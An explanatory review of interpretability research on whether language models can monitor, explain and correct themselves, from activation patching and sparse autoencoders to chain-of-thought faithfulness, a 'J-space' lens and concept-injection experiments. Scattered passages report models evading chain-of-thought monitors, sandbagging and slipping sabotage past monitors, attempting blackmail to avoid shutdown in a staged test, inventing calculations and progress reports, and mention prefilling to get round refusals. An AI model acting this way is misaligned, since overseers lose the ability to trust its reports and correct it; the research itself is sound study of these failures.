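# How far AI models can monitor, explain and correct themselves: the evidence from interpretability

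## What would it take for a network to monitor and explain itself?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers choose the training procedure, but training sets the billions of internal numbers that determine its predictions, and nobody writes down the rules the finished model follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those rules by studying the computations inside the network. Researchers have found some internal states that look like self-monitoring because they track a disturbance, a gap in the model's knowledge or a likely mistake.

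People wanted machines to explain their own decisions before language models existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s with a component for explaining its advice. MYCIN ran on explicit rules, so it could print the rule it had just executed, but a language model has no such rule to print.

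### From tokens to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers (OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96). The list that the network computes at one layer for one token is called an activation.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of this process that the field still uses. Each token has a running sum, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. What one layer writes therefore stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by writing the negative. For one token, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

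$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting list and the two terms are the contributions of layer $k$'s attention heads and of its MLP.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight, then copies a weighted mix of information from those tokens into the current token's stream. In "The capital of France is", a head at "is" can fetch what earlier layers wrote at "France". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately, transforming what is already in its stream and often adding remembered facts. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

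A model's earlier internal states can affect what it later writes about itself in two ways. They shape the words it has already written, which return as input and which anyone can read. Attention heads also read the activations at earlier tokens, which outsiders can see only with special tools. The architecture has no separate part for monitoring the rest, so any monitoring has to consist of further activations in the same residual stream.

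### Reading and changing activations

Most neurons (a neuron is one number in the list) respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern spread over many neurons, and letting the directions overlap a little. A direction that stands for something describable, such as a topic or a state of doubt, is called a feature. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis and list counterexamples to the idea that every concept is a straight direction. They also warn that finding one direction that controls refusals, for example, does not rule out other representations of refusal elsewhere in the model.

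To find features in bulk, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, by minimising

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary item is active and $D(z)$ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes using many items at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Each item is called a latent, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes SAEs, which reconstruct the residual stream, from the closely related transcoders, which reconstruct the output of the MLP. A transcoder predicts that output from the MLP's input, so it can replace a step of the computation and let researchers trace how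 one feature leads to the next. A circuit is a set of connected components that interventions confirm work together to produce a given behaviour.

A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a model's activations, needs far fewer resources. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand right answers and a thousand wrong ones and train a probe to tell them apart. The standard measure of success is the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with its value from another run.

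This example of patching uses invented numbers. The model has 32 layers, and the score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo".

| Run | Input | Change inside the network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The capital of France is | none | +5.0 |
| Corrupted | The capital of Japan is | none | −3.0 |
| Patched | The capital of Japan is | at layer 10, the activation at "Japan" gives way to the one at "France" from the clean run | +3.0 |

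The clean and corrupted runs differ by 8 points, and the patch recovers 6 of them, or 75%. The output now favors Paris even though the input still reads "Japan", so the activation at that spot must carry most of the information that decides the answer. Patching the word "is" at layer 10 instead raises the score only to −1.4, a recovery of 20%. At layer 25 the pattern reverses, and patching the country's token no longer matters while patching "is" restores nearly the whole difference. Between the two layers, attention heads have moved information about the country to "is", where the model uses it to produce the answer.

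Experiments on real models give less clear-cut results. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave ethical dilemmas to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In one run the model answered immediately, and in another it immediately predicted what it would choose after reasoning at length. Copying one layer's attention pattern from the prediction run into the answer run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between their outputs. The attention pattern therefore has a causal effect, but about three quarters of the difference comes from something else. Patching of this kind can also understate a component's role, because other components may compensate when an experimenter disturbs it.

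### Four questions about a signal

Suppose these tools turn up an internal state that runs high when the model's answer is wrong. It is tempting to announce that the model knows when it is wrong. That sentence runs together at least four questions:

1. Is a signal about the model's own state present?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Can the model report it?
4. Does it improve the answer?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A probe might pick out wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, yet every output might stay the same when researchers erase the direction the probe reads. In that case the signal is present but does not affect the outputs. Or suppose that steering a "doubt" feature downwards makes a model stop writing "probably" and "I believe". This signal does affect the outputs, but when asked why it hedged, the model may answer that it wanted to be polite. That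 answer is a confabulation, a plausible account of the model's own processing that the processing did not cause.

A model's report on itself can be informative without improving its answer. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of success from 0 to 1, once before solving a problem and once after. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when they rated their chances as poor. The researchers then built an outside controller, fitted on 100 separate problems, that uses both ratings to decide whether to accept an answer or order another attempt. The controller raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 1,859 questions from 48.3% to 56.9% without any change to the model.

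Extra attempts alone can produce more than half of that gain. Making four attempts at every question and aggregating them, without any self-ratings, reached 53.7%. The controller did better with an average of 2.4 attempts and at little more than half the cost, which suggests that the ratings direct effort to the right questions. But Cao and colleagues also found that the ratings hardly vary among several attempts at one question and do not reliably identify the best attempt, so they hid the ratings from the final selection step. Such ratings may reflect how hard a question looks more than whether a particular answer is wrong.

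A model often gains nothing from checking its work without outside feedback on whether its answer was wrong. Trying to improve an answer this way is called intrinsic self-correction. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews the research on it and reports that models fail to repair their reasoning errors without such feedback and frequently do worse after revising. It also cites work in which models failed even when told where the error was.

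### Monitoring and control

Psychologists have a vocabulary for the same gap in people. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides a mind into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an action at the object level.

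Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but cannot influence it. The ratings in the study by Cao and colleagues are close to this until the outside controller acts on them. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models built on the same framework, describes the reverse case, control without monitoring, in which a blanket policy is applied regardless of which outputs are right. Budget forcing, one of the rival methods that Cao and colleagues tried, is an example. Whenever the model stops reasoning before a set budget, the method appends a cue such as "Wait" to make it continue, whether or not the answer was already correct. This still raised accuracy from 48.3% to 51.5%, so an improved answer after further reasoning is poor evidence that the model had detected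 a mistake.

People don't set a high standard for self-monitoring and control. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it with 100% accuracy, but they later recalled 49%. This result doesn't show whether monitoring or control failed. The students may have misjudged what they knew, or they may have judged it well enough and stopped anyway. Nelson and Narens say the role of motivation needs more study.

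### When a report counts as introspection

The obvious way to learn about a model's internal state is to ask the model. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li imagines a language model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux and a user who asks why. The model will probably cite the symptoms. But suppose the user had suggested a diagnosis earlier, and the model tends to go along with such suggestions even when the clinical evidence supports a different one. A faithful explanation, one that names the factors that produced the output, would then have to mention the user's suggestion.

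Fluency is no help in telling the two apart. Training text is full of people describing their thoughts, in diaries and novels and interviews, and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this material a playbook for acting like an introspective agent, whether or not the model is one. In terms of evidence, what counts is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{fluent self-description} \mid \text{the model introspects})}{P(\text{fluent self-description} \mid \text{it does not})}$$

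If that ratio is close to 1, such a description should hardly change anyone's opinion. Nelson and Narens took a similar approach with human subjects, treating introspective reports as data to be explained, much as an optics specialist might examine a telescope for distortions instead of trusting the view through it.

So a report has to pass some test other than sounding right. Introspection here means an accurate report about an internal state, caused by that state. The term implies nothing about experience. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives four criteria for introspection.

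*Accuracy* requires the description to be true. A model fails this requirement if it claims knowledge it lacks or misdescribes how it added two numbers.

*Grounding* requires the description to depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model may call itself "a transformer-based language model", which is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned the phrase in training and did not inspect its own architecture.

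*Internality* requires the influence to occur inside the network rather than through the text. A jailbroken model may reread its own strange replies and conclude that something is wrong. That conclusion is sound and useful, but it doesn't meet the requirement, because any reader of the conversation could have drawn it.

*Metacognitive representation* is the hardest criterion to define. Lindsey's version requires the network to represent the fact that it is having a particular thought, before or while it reports that thought. An experimenter might stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and write "love" when it needs a noun. That report would be accurate and grounded, and its cause would be internal, but it would fail the criterion if nothing in the network represented the fact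 that it was having a thought about love until it had written the word.

Lindsey concedes that his experiments do not show such representations directly. They use concept injection, which means steering the model with the direction for a known concept and asking whether it notices anything. The results are indirect evidence because a push towards "love" does not by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked whether it has an unexpected thought. If the model answers yes after an injection and no without one, something in it must have registered at least that the state was unusual.

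Li proposes a different test, privileged access, which requires a model to describe itself better than a second model does when both have the same inputs, outputs and computing resources. A report could have the internal cause that Lindsey's criteria require and still fail this test if a well-informed outsider could have guessed everything in it. Barez and colleagues find the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one negative result they cite, models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, no better than they predicted that of other models. Li suggests training models to describe themselves faithfully instead of waiting for the ability to appear.

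## Do a model's explanations match what its circuits did?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had got its answer, it described a different method.

The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features and used it to draw an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The second feature works like one cell of a memorized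 addition table, and it feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine, and the model writes 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Neither path carries a 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. They recomputed the graph for the conversation that included this question and found that the same features produced the 95, so the model had not switched to the school method for the longer prompt.

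An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, built from transcoder features, so the researchers had to check it against the model itself. They found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in some unlikely places, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature does what its label says.

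Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums through whatever internal adjustments improved its predictions, and nothing forced the two to agree. They conclude that the model lacks "metacognitive" insight into this skill, although the same paper describes a circuit that tracks whether the model knows the answer to a question.

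One case doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers picked it from their successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, because it can be a request for a justification. A person who simply remembered that 36 and 59 make 95 might also answer it by describing carrying the 1. Still, the explanation clearly fails the accuracy criterion for introspection, so there is no need to apply the harder criteria.

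### Does written reasoning name what swayed the answer?

In the addition case, the model explained its answer after giving it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text is more likely to be accurate because the answer can depend on it. The mechanisms behind an answer are hard to read, so most researchers judge whether a chain of thought is faithful by looking for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

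A common test plants a cue. Researchers ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is there, the hint caused the switch and a faithful chain should mention it. One can then compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning names the cue}}{\text{all answers that switched to the cue}}$$

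For example, if 100 answers switch and 30 of their chains of thought mention the hint, the score is 30%. The score excludes answers that didn't switch, because a chain of thought needn't mention a hint that didn't change the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues warned that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Chen and colleagues gave the same warning about models trained to reason at length before answering in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Such training does seem to make explanations more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained this way, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without this training. But the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one type of cue, hints that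 invite the model to agree with the user.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. A model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't have decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions like this and finds that reasoning models do better than others but are "still not entirely faithful".

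Another approach is to tamper with the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. These tests show whether the text contributes to the answer, but not whether something outside the text also does.

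Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs to look for outside influences. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 to get its answer, much as its written steps described. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers acknowledge that their tools could have missed one.

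The researchers then posed the cosine problem again, this time with a user who claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5 in the next step, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine. It had worked backward from the user's answer, though its written steps appear to work forward from the cosine. Whenever the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps arrived at the new one. In the square-root problem, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested. The researchers picked these three examples by hand and knew what they were looking for, but the contrast suggests that the model may invent steps when it can't do the calculation.

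A chain of thought can also be true at every step but useless to an overseer because it omits the factor that mattered. *Lie to Me* credits earlier work with distinguishing monitorability, which is how useful a chain is to an overseer, from faithfulness, and with finding that monitorability varies sharply between model families. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a related gap between the reasoning open-weight models write before an answer and the answer itself.

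OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's description of the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

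OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no evidence of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text. The cause of the decrease is disputed, though both explanations leave overseers with less text to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI denies that the model's thinking has moved into a hidden layer and says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though this was not intended.

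### Which internal states can a model put into words?

People can't report most of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that the brain controls breathing and posture without our noticing, whereas we can describe and change a plan to go shopping. It introduces *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which looks for a similar division inside Claude.

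Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each output number moves when each input number moves slightly. Suppose someone nudges the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The nudge shifts the final-layer activation at that token and at every later token $t'$. On a single prompt, the slopes mix the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to need. To isolate the general part, the researchers average over tokens and over a thousand prompts:

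$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this averaged matrix and apply the model's own last step, in which a matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The output is a ranked list of words that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$. It works well in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones, where the network represents information in different coordinates.

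The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that combine just a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than a tenth of its variance.

One of their prompts, given to Claude Sonnet 4.5, is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the lens at the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers measure how much of the activation lies along the "spider" direction and how much along the "ant" direction, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answers 6 instead of 8.

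On 50 two-step questions of this type, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals takes effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

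Another experiment tests whether different parts of the network use the same representation. The researchers replaced the "France" direction with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered all three for China. The same edit had changed the input to three different lookups. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap made the intended answer rank first in 76, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts, especially number words, that the lens barely detected even before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't line up with the directions for single number words.

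The lens finds states that lead to words, so what it finds must be connected to what the model says, but need not be connected to silent reasoning. To measure the connection to silent reasoning fairly, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part carried 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it alone redirected the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

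### What the model keeps and loses without the J-space

Much of what a model does does not depend on these states. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" as the model processed it. When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" was visible in the lens during all of these tasks, but only the questions that required a report or an inference depended on it.

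In other cases the information doesn't enter the J-space until someone asks for it. To wrap text at a fixed width, a model has to track the number of characters in each line. While Sonnet 4.5 was doing this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap designed to change any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the model answered 46 without the swap and 65 with it.

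The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole by erasing the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, to disrupt its reasoning but not its speech. With the widest band, the model's accuracy on the two-step questions dropped from near perfect to near zero. It did much worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, translating and writing sonnets. It did almost as well as before at judging sentiment, spotting ungrammatical sentences, finding an answer in a given passage and answering multiple-choice questions.

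The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model doesn't have to hold a result in the J-space once it has written it down. If they are right, the model uses its chain of thought to solve such problems, and someone who reads it sees part of the computation. A model that performed as well while writing less would have to do more of the computation internally, where only a tool like the lens can reach it.

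### Is the J-space a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that the J-space has many of the functions of the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to that theory, the brain consists of many specialized processors that work mostly in isolation, and information becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to all of them. They mean that information in the J-space is available for report and reasoning, and take no position on subjective experience.

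Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic but list several differences between the model and the brain. In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, in an all-or-nothing step called ignition, and the first draft of the paper had not shown anything similar. The J-space also appeared too large, with about 25 active directions, while human working memory holds three or four items.

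Gurnee and colleagues ran new experiments in reply. They fed the model blends of two country names, in varying proportions, inside ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other, switching sharply at a threshold. To test capacity, they gave the model lists of unrelated words. Only about six of the words read so far were present in the lens at any point, with one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space has limited capacity but consider it unclear whether its limits resemble human ones.

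No experiment has resolved the objection about recurrence. The brain keeps a thought going by passing signals around loops, while a standard transformer passes them through its layers once per token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers might play the role of successive moments, and that writing a token and reading it back forms a kind of loop. These are analogies, and Dehaene and Naccache still count the transformer's lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain.

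Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, philosophers and researchers connected with the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, find the case for a global workspace inconclusive and remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes no strong view on the workspace comparison, which he finds the least interesting of the paper's claims. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of "cognitive space", and he replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. His replication matters more here than the comparison with the brain, because what a model can report would depend on what enters this space even if global workspace theory were wrong about people.

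The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two unrelated words. It also returns words without grammar. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and an explanation consists mostly of such relations. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, can express them, but they take more compute to run and their output is more likely to include made-up content. Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and to miss some of what matters, and he would use it mainly to generate hypotheses.

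### Three ways for an explanation to fail

These experiments can help show why an explanation was unfaithful, since explanations can miss the real cause for quite different reasons.

A model may be unable to report what caused its output. When Sonnet 4.5 wraps text, the character count that decides the line break stays out of the J-space. The model can give the count if asked, but the question itself changes what enters the J-space, so the answer doesn't show that the model has access to its reason for breaking the line. The two paths used to compute 36 + 59 may be inaccessible in the same way. Dehaene and Naccache suggest this and compare it with the fictitious accounts that people give of their own choices, but they admit that the evidence for the J-space is still thin. Lens readouts from a longer calculation are consistent with the idea. While Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers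 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens in that order. The model may therefore be able to report its intermediate results, but these don't explain how it added 4 and 17.

A model can also leave out something it could have said. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched the web for interpretability research, and the auditor gave it fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. As the model read them, "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were prominent in the lens. In its reply, the model didn't mention the results and described invented research progress instead. In another experiment, researchers had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of goals, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected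 option. The model was able to object to words written for it, since it nearly always corrected itself or stopped when the researchers wrote a factual error into its reply.

A concept can appear in the lens without influencing the model's behaviour, so a causal test is needed to show that an explanation left out a real influence. Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test on a staged scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 71% of its runs that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers erased lens directions such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognizing the test was therefore one influence on the model's behaviour, and the model didn't disclose it in more than a quarter of the original runs.

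Finally, the explanation may be invented. The carried 1 is the clearest example, because the model had already written the answer when it gave that explanation. The model also invented its claim to have used a calculator, although it made that claim before giving the answer. One explanation can also have several faults. In the cosine problem with the suggested answer, the model left out the user's suggestion, which had determined the result, and described a calculation it had not done.

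The distinction matters because encouraging candour can help only with what a model is able to say. Gurnee and colleagues tried a similar approach on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect and trained it on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles for the model. They then tested it without asking for reflections. In one test, the model had to write a progress report from transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one. An automated grader's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, mostly because the model now admitted the fabrication outright. When the researchers erased the lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22. The training made the model more likely to disclose a fabrication that was plain from the transcript, but gave it no new access to processing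 that never reaches the J-space.

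## Can a model notice a change made inside it?

In concept injection, researchers choose the internal state themselves, so they can check a model's self-report against it. Lindsey's study, first released in October 2025, covers nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1.

### How the injection test works

To get a direction for "dust", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded the activation at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words and subtracted their average:

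$$v_{\text{dust}} = h_\ell(\text{dust}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h_\ell(b)$$

The subtraction removes what all prompts of this form share, so the remaining vector should mostly represent dust. He then steered the model with a multiple of this vector, at the same layer, during a different conversation.

In that conversation, the user claims to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half the trials. The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection begins just before this question and continues through the model's reply.

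Lindsey had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the replies. A reply passed only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a steered model tends to bring up the concept regardless, and can then infer from its own text that something is wrong. Lindsey counted one reply as a failure because the model denied noticing anything, described its mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

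At the best setting, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 each passed about 10 of 50 trials (20%). Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers. The 20% rate is probably a little high because it comes from the best of many combinations of layer and injection strength. But the standard Claude models never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, whereas a model that was guessing would have raised some false alarms.

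The failures varied with the strength of the injection. The model often missed weak injections, while with strong ones the concept dominated the reply. Injected with "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything even though the concept appeared in its text. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random directions needed much stronger injections, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

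Later training also affected the results. Models trained only to predict text, the first stage of training, raised so many false alarms that none scored above zero overall. Some "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusals, also raised many. The standard models' lack of false alarms may therefore come partly from how Anthropic trains them to talk about themselves.

Lindsey tested two simple explanations for the model's reports of injected concepts. One was that an injection makes the model say yes to anything, so he also injected concepts while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often. The other was that an injection makes the model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming to detect an injection is the easiest way to do so. He therefore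 changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported the injection on 18% of trials.

### Can a model tell a planted concept from text or from its own intentions?

An injected concept might act like a word the model hallucinates in the prompt. To test this, Lindsey showed the model an ordinary sentence, injected an unrelated concept over its tokens, and asked it either to say what word came to mind or to copy the sentence exactly. All nine models did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So the injected concept had not overwritten the text. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, because earlier work showed that middle and late layers hold information more abstract than the words. The result is also fragile, and for the Opus models it weakened substantially when he removed the instruction to answer immediately.

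Another experiment used prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's reply for it. Some ordinary users can do this, and people use it to get round a model's refusals. Lindsey asked models for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, prefilled the reply with an irrelevant word such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

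The models could have disowned the word by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" didn't fit. To find out whether they also consulted their earlier activations, Lindsey injected the concept "bread" while the model processed the sentence before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting a random other word, or injecting "bread" after the forced reply, did not have the same effect. The model's judgement about what it had intended must therefore depend partly on its activations from before the forced reply. The effect peaked at a layer slightly over halfway through the model, where the injected-thoughts test did not work well, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

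The last experiment tested whether models can control their internal representations. Lindsey told the models to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely their activations aligned with the "aquariums" vector. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the representation faded by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the text. Lindsey acknowledges that this kind of control may not need introspection, because the model could be using the same mechanisms it uses to write about a topic on request.

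### Neurofeedback

Human neurofeedback shows people a live reading of their own brain activity so that they can learn to regulate it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method a few months before Lindsey's study. They chose a direction $w$ in the model's activations and scored many sentences by how far each one moved the activation along it:

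$$s = w \cdot h_\ell$$

They labelled each sentence's score as high or low and put the labelled sentences into a prompt. To test monitoring, they gave the model a new sentence and asked for its label. To test control, they asked it to shift its own activation towards one of the labels. The model's weights didn't change, so anything it learned came from the examples in the prompt.

Some directions came from a probe trained to separate morally wrong actions from acceptable ones, in sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Others were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, ranked by how much variation they account for. Models did better on directions that had a clear meaning and accounted for a lot of the variation than on lower-ranked components, which account for little of it and often have no obvious meaning. Ji-An and colleagues concluded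 that models can monitor and control only a limited "metacognitive space".

If the labels follow moral wrongness, a model can pass simply by learning from the examples that one label goes with bad behaviour, then reading the new sentence and judging it. Lindsey raised this possibility, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested it in two ways in *Can LLMs Introspect?*

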